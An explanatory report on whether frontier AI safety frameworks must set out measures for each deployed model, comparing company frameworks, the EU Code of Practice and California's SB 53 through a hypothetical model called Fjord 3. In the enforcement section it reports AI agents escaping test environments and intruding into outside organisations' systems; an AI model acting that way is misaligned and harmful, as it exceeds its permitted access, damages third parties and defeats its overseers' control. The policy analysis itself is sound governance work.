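# Whether frontier AI safety frameworks must specify measures for each deployed model

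## What safety frameworks are, and what it means to specify measures for each model

A frontier AI safety framework is a general document in which a developer of the most advanced AI models explains how it will assess and reduce severe risks from them. These are risks of very large-scale harm, from help with biological or chemical weapons, major cyberattacks, or AI systems that escape human control. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework. Some governments have national plans that serve a similar purpose for a whole country. Developers, regulators and outside critics disagree about how concrete a framework has to be, and in particular about whether it is adequate if it doesn't specify what the developer will do to make each model in use safe.

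METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework in September of that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that have published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Zhu (2026) still counted twelve in September 2026 in *Silent Revision*, a study of how the documents change.

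The number depends slightly on what counts as a framework. According to the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM has only summarised its existing practices, Samsung has a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and six other companies that made the Seoul promise had published nothing. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assesses models for the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is not among the twelve. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, found no framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, and urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one.

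### What the frameworks have in common

Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised stronger measures. A measure is a concrete step that lowers risk, such as filtering dangerous requests, limiting who may use the model, or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run). The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the pairing of a threshold with measures an if-then commitment. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer adds security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

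All twelve documents that METR compared in December 2025 contained deployment measures, eleven covered the protection of model weights, and nine had capability thresholds. Six of the twelve developers have since revised their texts, so these counts may have changed. The thresholds also differ between developers. In the versions METR compared, OpenAI's "High" level for biology covers meaningful help to a novice in making a known threat, beyond what 2021 tools allowed. Microsoft's "High" level covers help to a moderately skilled person with a known weapon or an expert with a new one. Developers can also change what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Meta's first framework ruled out releasing a model at its "high" level. Since April 2026, according to Zhu, Meta may release such a model if it has strong evidence that its measures reduce the risk to moderate.

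Frameworks also contain rules on who decides, but these are weaker. At NVIDIA, the decision depends on a risk score from one to five. A model that scores four needs approval from a business unit's leader, and one that scores five needs approval from an independent committee. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's judgements about a model, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks but often could not tell who had the final word or a veto. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute could not identify a body at Google DeepMind able to stop a release independently of the company's executives.

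### Where the detail can go

The framework is only one of four kinds of document that could state what a developer does about a given model.

A *model report* covers one model or release and gives its test results and the measures the developer applied. The system cards that many developers publish at launch are model reports, as are California's transparency reports and the Model Reports under the EU's Code of Practice. The Code pairs a general framework with a report on each model. Zhu left system cards out of the study because they describe how things stood at one point in time. Model reports mostly record what the developer has already done, whereas a framework sets out what it promises for future models.

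A *periodic risk report* comes out at intervals and covers all of a developer's relevant models as of a given date. Anthropic, for example, now issues one every three to six months.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on them. A model report can list test results and leave readers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, but in a safety case the developer has to argue that it is. The developer might argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if the model has it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The method is new to AI. In its September 2026 post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them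 as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Two months later, it listed them among the processes it had introduced.

### Three readings of the question

The demand that a framework "specify measures for each deployed model" can be read in three ways. On the strictest reading, the framework itself must list the measures for each model, so the developer has to amend it for every release. On a milder reading, the framework can stay general but must require the developer to publish a model report with the specifics. On the most permissive reading, the developer can set measures by capability level. Every model that reaches a level then gets the measures for that level, and nobody has to write anything about individual models.

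The industry's guidance follows the most permissive reading. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an association of leading developers, asks firms to describe the measures they plan "at each threshold", but only to the extent that describing them does not make them less effective. A developer with thin rules for each level but excellent system cards would fail the strictest reading, though it might pass the milder one, provided its framework requires it to publish the cards.

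### One measure, written three ways

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample text for a hypothetical developer, but a much simpler example can show the difference. Suppose a company called Norrland sells a model called Fjord 3, and the company's tests show that the model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Norrland's measure is a filter, which is a second, smaller model that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones.

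By capability level, Norrland's framework would read:

> Any model that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon will run behind a filter that blocks such help. We will test the filter before release.

An outsider can check that the rule exists and, by comparing it with an old copy, whether Norrland has loosened it. An outsider can also send Fjord 3 some borderline requests. If an answer looks unfiltered, Norrland may have broken the rule, or Fjord 3 may fall below the threshold, and only Norrland has run the test that would show which is true. The rule also sets no standard for how well the filter has to work.

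If the framework requires a model report with each release, the company publishes something like this on launch day:

> Fjord 3 was released on 2 March and is above the threshold for biological weapons. Filter version 7 scans every request and answer in the app and the API. It blocked 96 per cent of 2,000 test requests written by biologists. Forty vetted laboratories use the model without the filter.

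Outsiders can now check much more. Anyone can see whether the report came out on time and whether it covers what the framework demanded. If a programmer who does not work for one of the forty laboratories gets unfiltered answers through the interface, that shows Norrland's statement was false. Next year's report on Fjord 4 will show whether the blocking rate has dropped. Outsiders must still rely on Norrland for the 96 per cent figure, because the company has good reason to keep the test requests secret and only an auditor with access could check it. Bengio and colleagues note that no standard external audits of this sort exist yet. The report is also only a record, so if Norrland weakens the filter in April, it breaks no promise unless its framework forbids the change or requires a new report.

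On the strictest reading the specifics go into the framework itself:

> Annex B. Fjord 3 has a filter on all requests and answers that blocks at least 95 per cent of the test set. Only vetted laboratories can be exempted. Fjord 3 Mini has a filter on requests only, which blocks at least 90 per cent. Fjord 2 has been withdrawn.

The annex covers the whole range in one place, so a product on sale without an entry is easy to spot. Norrland is committed to the 95 per cent figure only until it amends the annex, which it will do often, so outsiders have to notice each change. Zhu examined 392 material changes to existing frameworks for which the developer had published some account of the revision, and found that readers of that account alone could not properly identify 64 per cent of them. For about half of those, the account did indicate the general class of commitment that had changed. The 64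 per cent is approximate, because language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently. Only a marked-up copy of the text showed every change. If Norrland rewrites the annex each month without publishing such a copy, outsiders could find it harder to hold the company to the annex than to a general rule that doesn't change.

### Why deployed models are hard to count

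Suppose that in May Norrland connects Fjord 3 to a service that orders DNA from a laboratory. The capability-level rule still applies as written, but the March report describes the system as it was before this change. The annex needs a new line if the change makes Fjord 3 a different model.

A deployed model is a model in use, either by the public (external deployment) or inside the company that made it (internal deployment). This definition does not settle when a changed model counts as a new one, and developers keep training a model up to its launch and often after it. In a company survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked whether the released version was the one that had gone through the final safety tests. OpenAI answered yes, and added that it had run its evaluations on an earlier checkpoint (a saved stage of training) and then confirmed the automated results on the final one.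 This procedure is sensible, but it means that tests of "the same model" can involve two sets of weights.

A developer can turn one model into many by fine-tuning it (training it further on narrower material), distilling it (training a smaller model on its outputs) or quantising it (storing its weights at lower precision, so that it costs less to run). Under a footnote in OpenAI's framework, which Zhu quotes, such variants ordinarily need no additional safety measures if the original was below the "High" threshold. This is a form of reused assessment, in which a developer relies on its assessment of an earlier model for a later, similar one. It will usually be reasonable, but it can go wrong. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Once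 a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can also make variants, and nobody has a full list of them.

A system can change while its weights stay the same. The developer may rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) or give the model a web browser, a payment account or wider permissions on a user's computer. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) attributes risk to the combination of model, tools, permissions and operating environment. On that view, Fjord 3 with the ability to order DNA would be a different hazard from Fjord 3 without it. Developers also run systems internally that the public never sees. OpenAI treats internal use as a separate stage between research and public release, with its own safety review, and monitors every internal deployment in which a model has tools.

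Any rule about "each model" therefore needs a second rule about substantial modification, meaning a change to a released model large enough to require a new assessment or report. The 2024 framework from Naver, the South Korean internet company, aimed for an evaluation every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. In July 2026 Naver replaced this numerical criterion with separate ones for context, use case and impact, which probably track the hazard better but are harder for an outsider to apply.

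### The argument for detail and the argument against it

The main argument for detail is that outsiders can check and enforce a specific commitment. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from older high-risk industries, and the median score was 18 per cent. They argue that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to predict what a company will do, to judge whether its planned response would be enough, or to establish afterwards whether it did what it promised. California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, but they find it legally unclear what would count as a violation. They also calculate that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so much more precision looks feasible today. Their scores measure what companies have written down, which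 may differ from what they do. Detail also matters because a biological weapons filter protects people only if it runs on the product an attacker is using, with that product's tools, and a general rule leaves open whether it does.

The main objections to specifying measures for each model are cost, delay, early obsolescence and paperwork. OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements for safety cases and stronger evidence slow its releases, though it considers the delay worthwhile. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, as reported in The Business Times' *‘Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity’*, describes safety work as "resource-intensive" and a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier, so staff could still be writing up one model when the next is due. Measures can also go out of date quickly because, as Bengio and colleagues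 point out in their 2025 update, the models, the science and attackers' methods all keep changing while developers build safeguards. A company that has promised a particular filter may be stuck with it after a better one exists. Even general frameworks change often, and METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from 2026. Stelling and colleagues, despite their criticism, concede that discretion may be pragmatic while the technology is this uncertain. Finally, a duty to write more can produce longer documents without making models safer. The 2025 update cites research finding that evaluation reports already leave out details, which makes them hard to interpret, and a company short of time could meet a stricter duty with more reports of the same quality.

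## The EU Code of Practice: a general framework plus a report on each model

The European Union has adopted something close to the milder reading. Under its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a developer's safety framework can be general, but the developer must also send the regulator a report on each model it puts on the market. The drafters also tried to address the cost objection by giving developers several ways to write fewer or shorter reports.

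### Legal standing and signatories

The duties come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Since August 2025 it has obliged companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms specific to those models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes one way to do so and sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted these commitments as independent experts appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, which published the text on 10 July 2025. Signatories must examine at least four risks: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The Code divides the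 commitments into numbered clauses called Measures and uses "mitigations" for safety measures in the ordinary sense.

Companies do not have to sign the Code, but according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that companies can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance some other way. Under the Code's own terms, however, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Article 56 of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, also allows the Commission to give a code general validity throughout the Union, but the Commission still describes this one as voluntary.

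Signatories can withdraw from the Code at any time, but companies that don't sign have the same duties under the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* advises these companies to explain how their own measures satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. They may also face more requests for information, including about changes to their models after release. A company that refuses to sign because it doesn't want to write about each model could therefore still have to do so when the regulator asks.

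By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Seven of the twelve developers on METR's list of published frameworks have therefore accepted the chapter, if Google's signature counts for Google DeepMind. The other five (Meta, NVIDIA, Naver, G42 and Magic) are not on the Commission's list of signatories, and neither are DeepSeek and Alibaba. Meta publicly declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

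### General rules in the framework, specifics in the report

Under Measure 1.1, a signatory's framework needs only a "high-level description" of the processes and measures the company uses or plans to use. The framework must also define measurable risk tiers, the Code's equivalent of capability thresholds, with at least one tier above the level the company's model has reached. It must describe, again at a high level, the measures each tier would require. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far, explain who inside the company is responsible for what, and describe any influence that governments or other outsiders have on the company's release decisions. None of this has to mention a particular model. Norrland's capability-level rule about filters would probably be specific enough for its tier.

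The specifics belong in the Model Report, mainly under Measures 7.1 to 7.3.

| | Framework | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | High-level description, by risk tier | Every safety measure on the model, how it meets the Code's standard, and its limitations; every security measure |
| Acceptable risk | The criteria, and the reasons for them | A detailed argument that this model meets them, with the safety margin |
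| Limits of the argument | Not required | Foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold |
| Versions of a model | Not required | Each version on the market or in use, with differences in risk and in measures |
| Test evidence | When the company will run lighter tests | All relevant results, the methods, and at least five random samples from each relevant test |
| Deadline | Two weeks before the model goes on the market | The day the model goes on the market |
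| Regular review | Every 12 months | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |

In the Model Report, the company must argue that the risk is acceptable, which makes the report closer to a safety case than to an ordinary system card. The company must also compare the risk when its safety measures are in place with the risk from a model whose full abilities testers have drawn out, so readers can see how much of the safety depends on the measures. If safety depends on them, the company must have tested the measures against people trying to bypass them.

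The duty to state when the argument would fail may matter even more. Norrland might write that the risk from Fjord 3 is acceptable as long as the filter blocks at least 95 per cent of the test requests and the model cannot order materials. If Norrland later wants to weaken the filter enough to materially undermine that argument, the Code requires it to reassess the model and rewrite the report before the change goes live.

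Outsiders gain less from this than the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office gets the framework unredacted, and the Model Reports with only those redactions that national security law requires. The public gets a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. A researcher who got an unfiltered answer out of Fjord 3 might therefore have no published statement to compare it with. This arrangement protects sensitive details, but it depends on the AI Office having enough staff to read the frameworks and reports. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting were worried about that in July 2025 and, in a statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, called for 100 staff in the Office's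 AI safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act.

The Code also leaves much to the company's judgement. It repeatedly uses the word "appropriate", which Stelling and colleagues disliked in company frameworks. But it does define the word, as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. The AI Office can use this definition in its arguments, though the definition will not settle whether a given filter is good enough.

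### Ways to write less

As a general principle, the level of detail should be in proportion to the risk. A company need not repeat any part of a model's earlier assessment that is still appropriate, and it can refer the AI Office to information already sent in another report. It may also write a single Model Report for several models, but only if its assessment and measures for one of them cannot be understood without reference to the others. A family of models that share a filter and a set of tests might qualify.

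The most elaborate relief is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. This is the Code's version of a reused assessment, and it works risk by risk, so a model might qualify for cyberattacks and fail for biological weapons. The company starts by choosing a safe reference model. That model must have gone through the full assessment, with an acceptable result and a Model Report at the AI Office, or else have been on the market before 10 July 2025. The company must know its design, abilities and safety measures well, which in practice usually means that it made the model itself, and must have no other reasonable ground to think the risks unacceptable. The new model then has to pass three tests:

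1. After looking for risks, the company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safety measures that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable ground to think the risk has risen.

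If the company is unsure about its measurements or about the reference model, it must allow a wide enough safety margin.

If a model passes for a given risk, the company does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk before release, and it need not give outside researchers free access to the model afterwards. If the model passes for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly update. The company need not publish a summary of the report on a similarly safe model, but it still has to write the report and show in it how the model meets each criterion. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

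This relief suits cheaper and smaller variants. A new flagship will normally fail the second test, because developers build flagships to score higher. A reference model must itself have completed the full assessment, which also seems to rule out a chain in which each model is slightly more capable than the last and none is properly examined. The exception for models released before July 2025 is harder to defend, because such a model can serve as the reference without ever having gone through the Code's process.

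After release, the company has to update a Model Report only when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the argument for acceptable risk. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, changes in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss involving it or a similar model, and better tests that cast doubt on the original results. Under California's law, the test is whether the developer has "substantially modified" the model. When the company's own deliberate change prompts a reassessment, the company must finish it before putting the change on the market. Each report must also outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, but the AI Office does not approve those plans in advance, whereas regulators of medical software can.

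A company must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. No update is needed if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. A company that replaces its best model every few weeks will rarely have to write one of these updates, because the second exception covers the weeks before a launch, and after the launch the old model may no longer be among the company's most capable. Customers might go on using the old model for another year, and the company would update its report only if one of the events above occurred.

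A company can also deliver a Model Report or an update up to 15 business days late if it immediately sends an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim version must contain the argument for acceptable risk and any news that changes the wider risk picture, so the delay mostly affects the evidence. Small and medium-sized firms, and those slightly larger, can give less detail to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary. They can also ask the AI Office for help arranging outside evaluation.

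These reliefs may not be enough if the number of models grows. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter. But the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed that threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or narrow the definition, since most of those models would no longer be at the frontier.

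### The Code applied to Fjord 3

Suppose Norrland has signed the Code and sells its models in the EU. It plans to release Fjord 3 on 2 March, so it must confirm its framework by 16 February. Before the launch, it must identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds measures and repeats the steps. Independent evaluators must also test the model. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, so the evaluators should have access by early February. Norrland sends the Model Report to the AI Office on 2 March. If it is running late, it sends an interim version that day and the rest within three weeks.

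In April Norrland releases Fjord 3 Mini, a smaller model trained on Fjord 3's answers. Norrland's reporting duties to the AI Office depend on whether Mini is a new model or a version of Fjord 3. The Code's glossary counts copies fine-tuned for different purposes, or with different tools or safety measures, as versions of the same model, but it gives no test for where a version ends and a new model begins. If Mini is a version, its description belongs in the report on Fjord 3, along with any differences in risk and measures. If Mini is a separate model with systemic risk, it needs an assessment and a Model Report, or a joint report with Fjord 3 if the two cannot be understood separately. If its training fell below the compute threshold and its abilities are well behind the frontier, the chapter may not apply to it.

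If Mini is treated as a separate model, Norrland would naturally try to show that it is similarly safe, with Fjord 3 as the reference model. Mini scores lower on every benchmark, so it meets the second test. The third is harder to meet because Mini's filter checks only requests and has a lower blocking target. Norrland would have to show that the weaker filter does not materially increase the risk, perhaps because Mini is too weak at biology to help an attacker much. If Norrland cannot show this, Mini needs outside evaluators for biological risk, even if it easily qualifies as similarly safe for cyberattacks and manipulation.

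In May Norrland connects Fjord 3 to the service that orders DNA. The Code lists access to additional tools as an example of a reason to update, and in the March report Norrland had called the risk acceptable only while the model could not order materials. Norrland therefore has to repeat the assessment, reusing the parts that still hold, and finish the updated report before customers get the tool. It must send the report to the AI Office within five business days of giving it final approval, with a log of what changed and why. Mini may be able to keep its status, because these comparisons are between single versions and the March version of Fjord 3 had no ordering tool.

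If Norrland had connected Fjord 3 to a calendar instead, it could reasonably have decided that its argument still held and written nothing in May. But the model's tools would still have changed, so Norrland could not have used the first exception to the six-monthly update. A new report would have been due by early September unless Fjord 3 was no longer one of the company's most capable models or another exception applied.

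### Industry objections and the final text

Companies opposed the drafts until days before publication. In July 2025 more than 45 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission's president in an open letter to postpone the AI Act by two years. The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reports that the companies called the guidelines unclear and argued that the Code went further than the law. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already called the Code unworkable.

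The Code's reporting duties are open to the complaint that they go beyond the law. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, an online copy of that part of the Act, the Commission may ask a provider for its documentation, whereas a signatory to the Code sends a report on every model without being asked. The duty has some legal basis, because the drafters drew partly on Article 56(5), which covers reporting commitments in codes of practice. A company that still thinks the duty excessive can decline to sign, though the prospect of more frequent requests makes that choice less free. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

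The Commission refused to postpone anything. The final text still required a full, unredacted report on each model, but made allowances for similar models, late delivery and small firms. The text alone does not show which of these allowances the drafters added under pressure and which they had wanted all along. Companies did get some time, because the Act delayed enforcement for a year and the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Google eventually signed the Code, as did Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which had both signed the open letter.

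### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office describes technical discussions with companies as a "first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and reserves its formal powers for cases where these discussions are not enough.

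It used the mildest of those powers within weeks. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. Some questions concerned training data and copyright. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the others covered security, independent outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. A company can skip outside evaluation and researchers' access after release for a similarly safe model, so the replies could show the AI Office how heavily companies rely on that exemption.

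The harder case began with two incidents that summer. In mid-July an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. At the end of the month, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had intruded into the systems of three organisations during tests. The Commission sent both companies further questions in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission has so far confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

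Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not enforce the rules while a model is under test, but that they apply once the model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

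The Code gives that second argument some support. Signatories commit to assessing risk throughout a model's life, including during development, and to isolating unreleased models so that they cannot copy themselves out. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. An incident with a model under test can also oblige a company to update the report on a similar model already on the market. But the report on a new model is not due until that model reaches the market. If the models that escaped had not yet been released, the AI Office may have had no Model Report on them during the attacks, only the high-level description in each company's framework.

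## California and New York: publish a framework, then report on each release

California also requires a general framework and a report on each release. Unlike in the EU, the developer publishes both documents on its own website, and the law does not assign any state office to review them. This keeps the paperwork light but leaves most of the checking to outsiders who can see only what the company chose to write.

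### Who SB 53 covers and what it requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial online copy, the act covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of the demanding duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

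The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The list does not include manipulation of large populations, which signatories to the EU Code must examine.

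A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include its capability thresholds, the measures it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, its internal governance, and the risks from models it uses only in-house. It must review the framework once a year, and publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of making a material modification. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the law does not define "material modification". The developer does not have to mention a particular model under any of the ten subjects.

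The specifics belong in the transparency report, which is due by the time the developer deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Most of this has little to do with safety. Large developers must add summaries of four things:

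- their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model under the framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps they took to fulfil the framework's requirements for that model

A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years.

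The Act requires no transparency report for models a company uses only internally, because it defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. Large developers instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. The Act also protects employees who work on these risks and report dangers or violations.

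### Why a careful company might write less

California's legislature did not set a standard for what a framework must contain. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for lawmakers shortly before the final votes, describes the bill as simply requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. But a large developer that fails to comply with its published framework violates the law, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

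Holding companies to the frameworks they write gives them a reason to be vague. Suppose Norrland's framework says that its filter will block at least 95 per cent of a test set. If the rate falls to 93 per cent after an update, Norrland has broken the law. If the framework says only that Norrland will apply "appropriate safeguards" to models above the threshold, the same drop probably isn't a violation. Both versions cover the subject the statute lists. A lawyer who wanted to limit the company's legal exposure would recommend the second, and the law doesn't reward the company for choosing the first.

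A vague framework also weakens the report on each model. Two of the four summaries cover assessments under the framework and their results, and a third covers steps taken to fulfil its requirements, so a company can report very little if its framework promised very little. Norrland would not have to publish the 96 per cent figure from its launch-day report, and if its framework did not call for a test of the filter, it might not have to mention testing it.

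The main counterweight is a ban on materially false or misleading statements. It covers what any frontier developer says about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and what large developers say about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban applies to blog posts and interviews as well as the required documents. Norrland could not keep its framework vague and then tell customers that its filter stops nearly everything, unless that was true or Norrland believed it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. But it is hard to prove that a promise of "appropriate safeguards" was false, so the ban does more to deter false specifics than to make companies offer specifics. It may even discourage a cautious company from publishing figures.

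This incentive may be weak in practice. The maximum penalty for each violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, and the penalty clause does not apply to smaller developers. Several companies had published fairly detailed frameworks before any law required it, and customers, investors and staff may value them. A company can also amend a rule that has become inconvenient, since the law requires a justification but not a marked-up copy or anyone's permission. The wording of a framework still matters a good deal once someone alleges a breach, as in the first alleged violation of SB 53, which concerns OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

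### When is a model "substantially modified"?

The Act does not define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer's framework must describe how the developer determines when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The attorney general has grounds to sue a company that ignores a clear test in its framework, but has much less to enforce if the test is "when we judge the change to be significant".

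A fine-tuned variant is the easiest case. Suppose Norrland trains Fjord 3 further on chemistry papers and sells the result to drug companies. The Act adds the computing used for fine-tuning to the original model's total, so the variant is still a frontier model, however short the extra training was. Norrland can treat it as a new model, which always needs a report, or as a version of Fjord 3, which needs one only if the modification is substantial. A gain in dangerous chemistry skills ought to count as substantial, but the Act does not specify this. The distilled Fjord 3 Mini is a harder case because it learned from Fjord 3's answers and is arguably not a modification of it. If the computing used for Fjord 3 does not count towards Mini's total, Mini may fall below 10^26 operations and need no report.

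Norrland would probably not have to report the connection to the DNA-ordering service unless its own framework required it. The Act defines a frontier model by its training, and adding a tool does not change the trained model. But the definition of catastrophic risk covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, provided the model materially contributed, so Norrland could hardly leave such a risk out of its assessments. The EU Code is clearer here because it lists new tools among the reasons to update a Model Report. In California, Norrland could leave the March report on its website unchanged. The ban on misleading statements might apply if in June the report still included a statement that Fjord 3 could not order materials, but not if it had never mentioned ordering.

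A new system prompt is even less likely to require a new report. Deleting an instruction to refuse certain biology questions could make Fjord 3 more dangerous in an afternoon, without any training or new software. A framework could require a new report after any change that raised the model's score on tests of dangerous tasks by a stated amount. That rule would cover all these cases, but a company would have to adopt it voluntarily.

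No California agency has a clear mandate to fill the gap. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, but it does not have to review the term "substantially modified". Separately, trade associations asked lawmakers to state that a developer has no duties for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified, but the final text includes no such statement.

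### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to the Assembly committee's account, a developer would have needed a comprehensive safety protocol before it began training such a model, including cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the model down. Before deployment, it would have had to assess whether that model could cause critical harm, keep the results, and make reasonable efforts to put safeguards in place. The bill would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, required outside audits, and created a state board to issue guidance and set auditing standards. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that the bill extended to derivatives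 of a model and would have required developers to take steps against downstream misuse.

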